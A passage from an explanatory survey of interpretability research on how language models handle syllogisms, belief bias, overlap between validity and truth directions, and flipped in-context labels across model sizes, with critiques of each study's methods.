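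*Middle-term corruption* changes only the second B:

> All A are B. All Q are C. Therefore, all A are

The premises no longer connect A to C, so B becomes the better answer. Components that restore the preference for C probably help link the two premises.

*All-term corruption* shows how information about the letters reaches the end of the prompt. It replaces every letter, as in "All D are E. All E are F. Therefore, all D are", so the prompt keeps its structure but no longer contains B or C. The researchers still compare the logits of B and C. A head carries information in favour of C if inserting its original output raises the logit difference, and in favour of B if inserting it lowers the difference.

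### From B to C

The circuit has four stages.

1. **Repetition.** The prompt ends with "A are", and the first time these words appeared, B came next. Heads 9.9, 11.1 and 12.1 attend from the end of the prompt to that first B and raise its logit. From about layer 10, the information at the last position favours B.
2. **Detecting the duplicate.** When the model reaches the second B, heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2 attend to the token just after the first B. They are induction heads, which find an earlier appearance of the current word and look at what followed it. The stream at the second B now contains information about both appearances.
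3. **Suppression.** At the position of C, head 11.10 attends to the second B more than to any other position and lowers B's logit. Kim and colleagues read this off the head's weights. For each of the 26 capital letters, attending to the letter makes that same letter less likely.
4. **Moving C to the end.** Heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 attend from the last position to C and copy it. From about layer 14, the information arriving there favours C.

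Suppose the repeating heads add (2, 0) to the logits for B and C. The later heads copy from C's position, which holds both the letter C and a signal that suppresses B, and add (−1, 2). The total is (1, 2), so C's logit is higher by 1. Without head 11.10, the later heads would add (0, 2), and the two logits would be equal.

The link between the last two stages is partly an inference. Head 11.10 writes its output at C's position, and Kim and colleagues say that this becomes crucial if later heads carry it to the end. (The head shares its number with one of the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 small, but the two belong to different models.)

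These steps don't require the model to represent what "all" means. A very similar circuit handles a task that involves no logic. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this signal to steer the model away from "John", which leaves "Mary". Kim and colleagues likewise describe their circuit as a form of error correction, unlike an expert's systematic use of rules.

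They tested the circuit with two kinds of ablation, replacing each ablated head's output with its average. Ablating the circuit's heads one by one steadily lowered the logit difference, so they call the circuit necessary. Keeping only these heads and ablating the rest restored the full model's performance, so they also call it sufficient. Both results held when they replaced the letters with numbers, or "All ... are" with "Each ... is".

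"Necessary" may be too strong a word for this. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that a model can have several circuits for one task that all pass such tests but share few components. Kim and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so the MLP layers, and any facts stored there, stayed in place.

### True and false premises

Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words to test the influence of belief. One set of 90 syllogisms had true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." Another 90 had at least one false premise, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond."

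When Kim and colleagues removed the circuit's heads, the model performed worse on both true and false premises. Keeping only the circuit restored much of the performance on true premises. On false premises, performance improved as they added the circuit's heads but remained below the full model's. They suggest that other heads encode belief biases and interfere with the circuit.

But if heads outside the circuit were pushing the model away from the valid answer, removing them should raise the score. Suppose the full model favours "blond" over "people" by 1.0, with the circuit contributing 1.4 and the other heads subtracting 0.4. The circuit alone should then score 1.4. A score below 1.0 suggests that the other heads were, on balance, supporting the valid answer.

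The interference account could still be right. The bias might come from the MLP layers, with heads outside the circuit normally suppressing it. Heads also affect one another, so their contributions don't simply add up, and averaging out more than 350 of them may do damage that has nothing to do with belief. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

The two sets differ in more than the truth of their premises. Both began as general statements rated as fully true in GenericsKB, a collection of common-sense sentences. Kim and colleagues chained pairs of these statements, added "all", and had GPT-4 help sort the results. The false premises are therefore likely to be overgeneralisations like "all people are blond" rather than flat contradictions of memorised knowledge like "all dogs are fish". The set with true premises has 70 different middle terms (the word in B's place),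 and the set with false premises has 35. Some of the difference between the sets could come from these particular words.

### Changing the subject

A second experiment looked for the influence of knowledge more directly. Whatever A stands for, C follows from the premises, so replacing A should make no difference to a model that goes by form alone. Kim and colleagues replaced the subject and measured the change in the logit difference:

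| | Average drop | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 0.66 | ±1.27 |
| Letters | 0.00 | ±0.64 |

With real words, the logit difference dropped by about three times its original value. This implies a fall from roughly 0.22 to −0.44, so on average the model went from slightly favouring the valid answer to favouring the middle term. The subject "men" evidently contributes to the answer "mortal" in a way that another subject doesn't.

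Kim and colleagues report a large spread but don't say what it measures. If it is a standard deviation over at least 90 prompts, the standard error of the average is at most about 0.13, so the average drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the changes are also roughly normally distributed, replacing the subject raised the logit difference in about three prompts out of ten.

In the letter version, both the old and the new subject are arbitrary letters, so the effects of swapping one for the other should average out to about zero even if the model relies heavily on the subject. The spread of 0.64 indicates that individual letters did matter, about half as much as words. The contrast between 0.66 and 0.00 is therefore partly a result of the design.

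It is also unclear whether this influence is a bias. Replacing the subject lowered the score, so the original subject had been helping the valid answer. If the cause were belief bias, the original subject should help when the conclusion is believable and harm when it isn't, but Kim and colleagues report a single figure for all real words. The drop could also reflect word association, since "men" and "mortal" often occur together in stock examples of logic.

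Neither experiment identifies the interfering heads. The first shows that the circuit is incomplete for false premises, and the second changes the prompt without locating the effect inside the model. Kim and colleagues searched for heads that carry information to the end of the prompt and got noisier results with real words than with letters, but they did not single out particular heads and test them for belief bias.

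*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that heads outside a circuit matter for errors. It tested circuits for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. Four circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. One circuit recovered about 96% of the model's average logit difference but reproduced only 15% of its errors. A circuit can therefore look nearly complete by the kind of average that Kim and colleagues used and still leave most of the model's mistakes unexplained.

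Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's exact wrong answers. With these heads restored, the hand-built circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors on a new set of prompts, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. A similar search on syllogisms with false premises could identify the belief heads, which have so far only been inferred.

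Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, identified content-sensitive components, though in everyday causal reasoning. They asked questions such as whether soup on a table gets warmer when someone turns on the stove. They changed single words to find neurons that respond to the specific content and others that respond to the abstract structure, then disturbed each group. The content-sensitive neurons were disproportionately responsible for the similarity between the model's answers and people's. However, these questions require knowledge of the world, so using content is often appropriate.

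### Fifteen valid forms

Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-2 medium on all 15 syllogistic forms that are valid without further assumptions. The table groups them by the order of the terms in the two premises. In every conclusion, A comes before C.

| Order of terms | Accuracy by form (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| B–A, B–C | 84, 68, 53, 22 | 57 |
| B–A, C–B | 68, 53, 24 | 48 |
| A–B, B–C | 67, 59, 43, 18 | 47 |
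| A–B, C–B | 24, 9, 8, 4 | 11 |

The circuit was necessary for ten of the forms and sufficient for five. These five include all four forms on which the model's accuracy was at least 60%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the circuit contributes to syllogistic reasoning in general. All five use only the quantifiers "all" and "some". Accuracy on the ten forms with "no" or "not" averaged 27%, well below chance.

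The order of the terms suggests a simpler process. In the last row, both premises end in B, and the model almost always answers "B". For example, given "All A are B. No C are B. Therefore, no A are", GPT-2 medium preferred B to C in 92% of cases, although "no A are B" contradicts the first premise if there are any As. Word order can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy varies widely within the other rows. The circuit seems to produce valid conclusions when suppressing the repeated term happens to leave the correct term.

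### Other models

Outside GPT-2, Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern of suppression in Llama 3.2 1B and the two larger Pythia models. In Qwen2.5, the suppression happens at the last position instead of at C. The two smallest Pythia models showed no stable pattern. The table gives percentage accuracy on syllogisms of the original form.

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
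| Pythia-70M | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 12 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 99 | 40 | 51 |
| Pythia-1B | 30 | 31 | 43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100 | 81 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 99 | 90 |

If world knowledge makes models less likely to draw unbelievable conclusions, they should do worse on false premises. Llama and both Qwen models did, by 6 to 11 points. But three of the four Pythia models did better on false premises, by 9 to 12 points, and the fourth failed on both sets.

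With 90 prompts in each set, most of these gaps could be due to chance. Only the 9-point gap in Qwen2.5-1.5B is more than twice its standard error. The results are therefore equally weak evidence for a reversed bias in Pythia and for the ordinary bias in Llama and the smaller Qwen model.

The difference between letters and words is much larger. Pythia-410M got 99% right with letters and 40% with true premises. Beliefs can't easily explain this, since they should favour a true conclusion. However, answering with the middle term also gives a true statement in these prompts ("all men are humans"), and it may often be the more familiar one. Knowledge could therefore lead the model to an answer that is true but doesn't complete the syllogism.

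Pythia-160M scored 0% with letters, meaning that it preferred the repeated letter every time. A model with the first stage of the circuit but no effective suppression would do the same. Size alone may not explain the score, because *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a suppressing head in a model with 160 million parameters.

### Would the circuit complete an invalid argument?

Every syllogism in the study has a valid completion. The study therefore can't show a model accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, which is the error that override cannot explain. It can't show that the circuit distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones either. Consider this prompt:

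> All B are A. All B are C. Therefore, all A are

C does not follow, because some As may not be B. But B is still the repeated letter, and once the model has suppressed B and read A as the subject, only C is left. The circuit as described should therefore favour C here as well.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, tested this kind of prediction with a different argument form. They worked with base models, before any post-training. The first prompt below has a valid completion, "Sam made dinner". In the second, the same strategy of picking the name that appears only once gives "Ann had lunch", which does not follow:

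> If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,

> If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,

Chan and colleagues gave 7,600 prompts of each kind to 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most models completed most prompts of both kinds in the predicted way. The researchers did not look inside the models, so other mechanisms could produce the same answers. But the result shows that correct completions of valid arguments are poor evidence that a model is sensitive to validity.

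They argue more broadly that a base model's invalid conclusions are not failed attempts at logic, and that its mechanisms may not carry over to models trained to follow instructions. Their reason is that a base model predicts likely text, which includes mistakes such as a textbook's example of a fallacy. They name Kim and colleagues' study as one of those affected. Kim and colleagues partly address this concern, having found almost the same activation patterns in a version of GPT-2 medium trained further on argumentative texts. But that training did not teach the model to answer a user's question.

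### Circuits for judging arguments

Researchers have since cited the syllogism circuit as an explanation of belief bias in validity judgements. In their SemEval paper, for example, Akinfaderin and Diallo describe it as mechanistic evidence for content effects. This explanation goes beyond the original experiments, in which no model labelled an argument valid or invalid.

Most later circuit studies of logic also ask models to produce an answer. *A Implies B* (2024) analyses a propositional reasoning problem in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) examines inferences over several written steps. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) covers Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but uses only prompts that the models answer correctly, so it can't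 explain their errors. This filter left 35% to 40% of the prompts for Llama and Mistral.

Two other studies examine judgements, though not of syllogisms. *The Validation Gap* (2025) studies how small models check worked arithmetic for mistakes. It identifies "consistency heads", which attend strongly when the result of the calculation matches, or fails to match, the number given as the final answer. A solution can be consistent and still wrong if the same wrong number appears in both places. Patching a few of these heads made four models better at detecting such errors. As in belief bias, the models seem to rely on an easier property, agreement between two numbers, instead of checking whether the solution is correct.

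*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) studies reasoning models that evaluate solutions. The researchers took activations from an invalid answer and inserted them, one layer at a time, while GPT-OSS-20B evaluated another answer, which often changed the verdict. This is unsurprising in the early layers, where inserting activations is much like replacing the text. But the verdict also changed fairly often at layers where a probe could read the model's assessment of whether the reasoning was valid, which suggests that the model uses this information.

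None of these studies traces individual heads while varying believability and validity separately. Bertolazzi and colleagues varied both, but they looked for directions in the residual stream rather than for circuits.

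## Why does a believable conclusion look valid to a model?

A model may accept a believable conclusion as valid because it represents truth and validity in similar ways, according to a study by Bertolazzi and colleagues that appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. In ten models, the direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" overlaps with the direction that separates "true" from "false". Adding the truth direction can change a model's answers about validity, and vice versa. Biased labels do not fully explain the overlap. It is less clear whether the model mixes truth and validity when it judges an argument or only when it answers, since "valid" and "true" are both affirmative answers.

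### Two tasks and two directions

Each model did two tasks. In one, it judged the 1,280 syllogisms, about 42% of which are valid. In the other, it labelled single statements without premises, such as "All evergreens are pines", as "true" or "false". The 1,056 statements were possible conclusions of the same syllogisms, so the tasks share most of their vocabulary.

Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a validity vector and a plausibility vector as differences in mean residual stream activations just before the answer. They grouped the prompts by the model's own answers, so a valid argument that the model labels invalid counts toward the "invalid" average.

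To check that a vector controls the model's answers, they measured its *steering power* at each layer:

steering power = answers that flip ÷ all answers

The researchers steered the model away from its original answer, adding the validity vector when the answer was "invalid" and subtracting it when the answer was "valid". A steering power of 1 means that every answer flipped. They did not rescale the vectors, so each change was as large as the distance between the two averages. In Qwen2.5-32B, both vectors had almost no steering power in the early layers and a power close to 1 in the late layers.

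### How similar the directions are

The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If the validity vector is (2, −1) and the plausibility vector is (2, 1), their similarity is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0.

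Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the similarity over the layers where both vectors had a steering power above 0.75. For Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, with and without chain of thought, they report a range of 0.48 to 0.64 in the text and 0.53 to 0.64 in the figure caption, a discrepancy that does not affect the argument.

They also computed vectors for two control tasks. The first was to judge whether one term is broader or narrower than another, as "trees" is broader than "pines", using the same ten sets of terms as the syllogisms. The second was to judge whether a request was harmful or harmless. The validity vector's similarity was 0.10 to 0.13 with one control vector and −0.12 to −0.17 with the other. So the overlap between validity and plausibility isn't merely a result of both tasks having two possible answers or using the same nouns.

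The vectors also worked across tasks. Adding the plausibility vector while a model judged an argument could turn "invalid" into "valid", and adding the validity vector while it judged a statement could turn "false" into "true". Nine of the ten models had at least one layer with a steering power above 0.75 across tasks. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, steering power reached about 0.5.

### Does more overlap mean more bias?

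If models confuse validity with truth because the two directions overlap, models with more overlap should have a larger content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with three wordings of each prompt, with and without chain of thought. They dropped three of the 60 combinations, in which small models answered directly although the prompt told them to reason first. A regression on the remaining 57 gave:

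content effect = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (for direct answers only)

Each model could also have its own offset, but these were small. The coefficient for similarity is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 1.01. Increasing similarity from 0.48 to 0.64 raises the predicted content effect by 0.09, about half as much as switching from chain of thought to direct answers does.

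The 57 points come from only ten models in three families. When answering directly, the three Qwen2.5 models had content effects of 0.35 to 0.42, and none of the other seven exceeded 0.22. If the Qwen2.5 models also have the most similar vectors, some other difference between the families could produce much of this correlation.

### Biased labels

A biased model is more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, so its "valid" group contains a larger share of believable conclusions than its "invalid" group. Sorting arguments by the model's answers therefore builds some plausibility into the difference between the groups. Bertolazzi and colleagues do not discuss this problem.

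Their published accuracies are enough to estimate how serious it is. In the test set, about 67% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had believable conclusions, against 38% of those it called invalid. Suppose that the stream held just two unrelated numbers, one for validity (+1 or −1) and one for plausibility (+1 or −1). With the model's actual labels, the two vectors would be:

validity vector = (1.20, 0.60)

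plausibility vector = (0, 2)

The truth and validity vectors have a similarity of about 0.45, although this imaginary model stores truth and validity separately. The control tasks can't detect an excess of believable conclusions, because it would not make the validity vector resemble the harmlessness vector.

When Qwen2.5-32B uses chain-of-thought reasoning before it answers, its labels hardly depend on believability, and the same calculation gives a similarity of only 0.04. For Qwen3-14B, the calculated similarity is slightly below zero. But the measured similarity stayed at about 0.5 or higher in both models, so biased labels can't explain most of the overlap.

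The model's labels could still explain part of the regression. The more biased a model is, the more plausibility its labels add to the validity vector, so similarity and content effect would rise together even if overlap had no influence on the bias. Researchers could avoid this by computing the validity vector only from arguments the model judged correctly, with equal numbers of believable and unbelievable conclusions in both the valid and invalid groups.

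### A shared "yes"

The vectors have little effect until the late layers, where a model turns its computations into a word. Both vectors might include a general "yes" component, because "valid" and "true" are affirmative answers and "invalid" and "false" are negative ones. This would make the vectors similar even if the model computes truth and validity separately in earlier layers.

Models seem to have something like a general "yes". *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists a neuron that raises the logits of "true" and "yes" and lowers the logit of "false". In *From Directions to Cones* (2025), truth vectors worked about equally well whether models had to answer "yes" or "no", or "true" or "false". When the models could answer freely, they sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein".

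Preparing to answer also affects the truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that asked whether a statement was correct with prompts that contained only the statement. The question changed the direction only when the prompt also ended with a cue to answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues took all their vectors from the position just before an answer.

The control tasks don't settle this either, because none of their answers means yes or no. The answers are "hypernym" or "hyponym" (a broader or narrower term) and "harmful" or "harmless". A better control would be a task with answers such as "correct" and "incorrect" that has nothing to do with world knowledge or logic, like checking whether two strings of letters match.

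The same objection applies to cross-steering. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that steering a model along a truth direction made it more accurate when the right answer was 1 and less accurate when it was 0. The paper points out that this pattern could come from either a truth feature that the model uses or a general bias toward one answer.

The size of the effect suggests that the plausibility vector does more than make a conclusion seem true. The vector is the average difference between statements that the model labels true and false, so adding it should have roughly the same effect as replacing a false conclusion with a true one. That replacement makes Qwen2.5-32B about 35 percentage points more likely to answer "valid", but adding the vector at its most effective layer flips more than three quarters of the model's verdicts. The difference would make sense if the vector also contained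 a general tendency to answer "yes", although adding a vector artificially could also have effects that a real conclusion does not.

A more direct test would replace the answer words with letters. In half of the prompts, "A" would stand for "valid" and "B" for "invalid", and in the other half the reverse, with the same arrangement for "true" and "false". Averaging over both halves would cancel out the effect of the letters. If the two vectors were still similar, the overlap would have to come from something other than the answer words, though it could still come from an abstract "yes" that the model computes before it chooses a letter.

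### Validity before the answer

Models can represent validity separately from their answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "YES" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions did not follow. Yet when tested on forms of argument it had not seen, a probe trained on the correct labels ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The probe can't have relied on the model's answer, which never changed.

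Most of this information had reached the output. The model's yes–no margin (the logit of "YES" minus that of "NO") ranked the conclusions correctly 89% of the time. But the margin was positive even for invalid conclusions, so the answer was always "YES". Moving the threshold alone raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

A general "yes" component in the plausibility vector could cause the opposite shift by adding the same amount to every margin. The model would then call more arguments valid without getting better or worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. In signal detection theory, this kind of threshold shift is a change in response bias.

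However, Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that a false conclusion in this task might stand out because it is implausible. The probe could therefore have relied partly on plausibility. They ruled this out only in a second task, about an ant's final position on a grid, where no answer is more plausible than another. In that task, the probe ranked a true answer above a false one 70% of the time on short paths and 58% on long ones.

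Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, varied validity and plausibility separately. Their probes, trained on the correct labels, detected both properties best in the third quarter of the layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, they predicted whether each argument was valid by comparing its activations with stored examples of known validity. Steering the model according to that prediction raised its accuracy from 78% to 93%. The activations therefore contained better information about validity than the model's answers did, although the comparison may have worked by recognising familiar syllogistic forms. Valentino and colleagues do not report how similar the validity and plausibility directions were, so their probes can't show whether the two directions already overlap before the model chooses an answer.

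Some evidence for a link between truth and inference doesn't depend on a verdict. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) placed premises before a related statement and used probes to measure how true the model represented each to be. Moving the premises' representations along the truth direction also moved the statement's. A model's truth direction may therefore represent something like "acceptable in this context", which would cover both known facts and conclusions that follow from the text.

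### Correct answers and bad reasoning

The clearest sign that models blend their judgement of the answer with their judgement of the reasoning comes from mathematics. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tested models on solutions with a correct final answer but flawed reasoning, such as a missing step or steps in the wrong order. Nine leading reasoning models were at least 90% accurate when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. When only the answer was right, the best of them, Claude Fable 5, detected only 83% of the flaws, and GPT-5 detected 52%. People graded an easier selection of these solutions with 75% accuracy, only six percentage points below their accuracy at solving the problems.

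The researchers then trained a probe on GPT-OSS-20B to tell sound solutions from flawed ones, using only cases the model had graded correctly. It was 89% accurate on new cases of the same kind, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions the model had accepted. This result is not very informative by itself, because the model's verdict matched the truth in every training case and the probe may have learned to predict the verdict instead.

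A second probe avoids this problem because its training data included flawed solutions that the model had accepted, labelled as flawed. It still did little better than chance on such cases, which is harder to explain by a shared "yes" alone. This suggests that the model had no easily readable record of the flaws it missed. If the model had judged the reasoning correctly and only its answer had been biased, the second probe should have recovered that judgement.

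Changing the final answer to a wrong one in the model's activations alone reversed 52% to 86% of verdicts across four open models. A careful grader would have rejected these solutions either way, so the models were treating a correct answer as evidence of correct reasoning. It is uncertain how far this applies to syllogisms, because a right answer is reasonable, if imperfect, evidence that the steps leading to it were right, while a true conclusion is much weaker evidence that two given premises imply it.

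### The chain-of-thought puzzle

Chain of thought significantly reduced the content effect across the ten models, but the similarity between the two directions did not change significantly (p = 0.625), and cross-steering still worked. If the overlap between the directions causes the bias, it is odd that the bias can almost disappear while the overlap remains.

One possible explanation is that written reasoning gives the model stronger evidence about validity. Suppose that a model answers "valid" when this score is positive:

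score = evidence from logic + push from belief

When a model answers directly, the logic of a valid argument might contribute +0.5 to the score, while an unbelievable conclusion contributes −1. The total is −0.5, so the model wrongly answers "invalid". If the model reasons in writing first, the logic might contribute +3. With the same −1 from belief, the total is +2, and the model answers correctly. The bias no longer shows in the answer, although belief affects the score as much as before.

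The activations partly support this idea. When Bertolazzi and colleagues projected them into three dimensions, many direct answers lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". With chain of thought, the groups were tighter and farther apart.

Alternatively, the model may already have reached its answer in its written reasoning. At the last position, it then only has to convert "the conclusion follows" into "valid", and the overlap there reflects little more than the shared "yes". To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could compare believable and unbelievable arguments with the same validity. If belief still affects the score at the last position, the believable arguments should lie farther toward "valid" along the validity direction. If the written reasoning has already determined the answer, the two groups should differ little.

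Bertolazzi and colleagues do not resolve the puzzle, but suggest tracking both directions through the whole written reasoning. The mathematics study did this kind of tracking and found that the bias grew. Its researchers trained further probes at ten points in the written reasoning, again using only cases that the model had graded correctly. For flawed solutions that GPT-OSS-20B went on to accept, the probes' estimated probability that the solution was sound rose from near 50% at the start to above 80% just before the verdict.

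Chain of thought doesn't always help much with syllogisms either. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) scored models by multiplying accuracy by one minus the size of the bias. Chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 50.8 to 81.7, but Mistral-7B's only from 30.2 to 34.3. They argue that a model can still judge by content when it writes out its reasoning.

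### One blended judgement or two competing sources?

Competition involves two sources, a stored fact and a stated premise, whereas conflation involves a single judgement that mixes truth with validity. The two accounts make different predictions:

| Test | Competition | Conflation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a biased model to restate the premises it reasoned from | It replaces false premises with facts | It restates them correctly |
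| Teach a model a new fact, then use it as the conclusion of an invalid argument with true premises | No change | It accepts the argument more often |
| Remove the heads that favour memorised answers | Less bias | Little change |
| Compare models with more and less similar directions | No particular pattern | More similarity goes with more bias |

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested only the last prediction, and their result favours conflation, though the doubts about biased labels and model families still apply. They did not vary the truth of the premises independently of the conclusion, so their syllogisms can't distinguish the accounts in other ways. They conjecture that models conflate the two properties because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises.

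Maraia and colleagues take a position between these two views. They believe that models can represent an argument's structure well enough, but that signals about its meaning interfere with how they reach an answer. In this account, the competition is still there, but it is between the form and content of the same argument rather than between a memorised fact and a premise. If they are right, a model should judge an argument better when letters replace its nouns, and moving its activations toward those of the abstract version should reduce the bias. The conflation view makes the same predictions, because an argument about As and Bs has no believable conclusion to mistake for a valid one.

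## Does a larger model follow the prompt more or less?

Larger language models follow the prompt more in one kind of experiment and less in another. If every example in a prompt has the wrong label, large models tend to learn the reversed labels, while small models mostly keep using the usual ones. But if a single sentence in the prompt contradicts a fact, larger models answer from memory more often than smaller ones do. The two experiments probably measure different abilities, since a small model can copy a false answer from the prompt without being able to learn a new rule from examples. There is little evidence that belief bias falls as models grow.

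### Flipped labels

Flipped labels, such as "negative" for praise, make the examples in a prompt contradict a model's semantic prior. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They tested five model families, now several generations old: GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. The six tasks each had two possible labels, and included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt contained 32 examples, 16 per label. The researchers flipped a growing share of these labels but always scored the model's answer against the true label.

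The accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat as the share of flipped labels rose. When every label was flipped, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, and to as low as 31% for PaLM. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50%.

The difference between 50% and 22.5% matters because the two scores have different explanations. Suppose a model can recognise the sentiment of 90 reviews out of 100. After flipped examples, its accuracy depends on what it does with them:

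| What the model does | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Uses the labels' ordinary meaning | 90 |
| Guesses | 50 |
| Applies the reversed rule | 10 |

At 50%, the semantic prior no longer determines the answers, but the model may not have learned the reversed rule. It could be guessing, or applying the reversed rule to half of the reviews and the ordinary meaning to the rest. To score below 50%, it has to apply the reversed rule more often than not. If *a* is its accuracy with correct labels and *f* is the share of answers that follow the reversed rule, then:

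accuracy with flipped labels = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

For text-davinci-002, *a* is 0.903 and the result is 0.225, so *f* is about 0.84. The model behaved as if it had applied the reversed rule to 84% of the texts.

If *a* is 0.5, the formula gives an accuracy of 50% whatever the value of *f*, so the test can't show whether a model that can't do the task has overridden a prior. The largest GPT-3 model was at chance on two of the six tasks even with correct labels. Part of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from small models being bad at the tasks.

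OpenAI didn't publish the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, and the models may differ in training as well as size. PaLM provides the cleanest comparison, because its three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) had the same training data.

### Learning the rule without a conflict

Wei, Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" for complaints and "bar" for praise. These words have no relevant meaning to override, so the test measures only whether a model can learn the rule from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. In deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models stayed near chance, while the largest scored well above it.

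Larger models are therefore better at learning the rule, but some models that could learn it still didn't apply it when it contradicted the labels' ordinary meaning. On film reviews, text-curie-001, a medium-sized InstructGPT model, followed the examples 74 percentage points more often with unrelated labels than with flipped ones.

Training also affects how readily a model abandons the ordinary meaning. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google instruction-tuned, meaning it was trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. With unrelated labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the smallest PaLM, so instruction tuning helped it learn rules from examples. But with flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. Wei, Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens semantic priors more than it improves rule learning.

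Wei, Hou and colleagues largely reversed this effect in a follow-up, *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2023). They trained Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets, replacing the labels with about 30,000 arbitrary symbols and leaving out the instructions, so the model had to work out each task from the examples. None of the training prompts contained flipped labels.

They then tested the models with four flipped examples per label. This time they also flipped the correct answers, so a higher score means the model follows the prompt more. Symbol tuning raised the score by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 points in the 62-billion-parameter model and 34.0 points in the largest.

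Even so, the average score was not significantly above chance. The tuned models had mostly stopped relying on the labels' ordinary meaning, but they applied the reversed rule reliably on only some datasets. The smallest model also lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary tasks with meaningful labels, apparently because it had become less able to use its semantic prior when that prior was helpful.

### A theory based on noise

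Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*. They replace the language model with a single simplified attention layer that learns to predict a number from a few examples. Its inputs vary a lot in some directions and little in others, much as words like "positive" might matter more for a sentiment task than words like "just". The model's size is *r*, the number of directions it can use.

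The argument has three steps:

1. The best small model keeps the *r* directions with the most variation and ignores the rest.
2. A larger model keeps the same directions and adds weaker ones.
3. Each added direction brings in some error, because the model has only a few examples to learn from.

If the correct answer depends only on the directions that the small model already uses, the larger model's extra error is approximately

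extra error ≈ (*r*′ − *r*) ÷ *M* × (signal strength + label noise)

Here *r*′ is the size of the larger model and *M* is the number of examples. Suppose there are 16 examples, the smaller model uses 2 directions, the larger model uses 10, and the signal strength is 1. Without label noise, the larger model's extra error is (10 − 2) ÷ 16 × 1 = 0.5. Label noise of 1 doubles the extra error to 1. The larger model does better if the answer also depends on the weaker directions, so the theory doesn't imply that smaller models are better in general.

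Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a more complex model with several attention heads. They also tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 16 examples per prompt. The larger models lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose.

However, the theory treats wrong labels as random noise, whereas a prompt with every label flipped follows a consistent rule. The effect of flipping every label doesn't depend on size in either model. In the single-layer model, the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels in the examples, so it reverses too, while in the model with several heads it stays the same. Neither model gives the labels a meaning in advance, so neither has a semantic prior to override. The theory may explain why a few wrong labels disturb larger models more, but it doesn't explain why mainly larger models learn a complete reversal.

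### Can small models learn flipped labels?

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that small models can't follow flipped labels in a prompt at all. He tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. The rate is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one.

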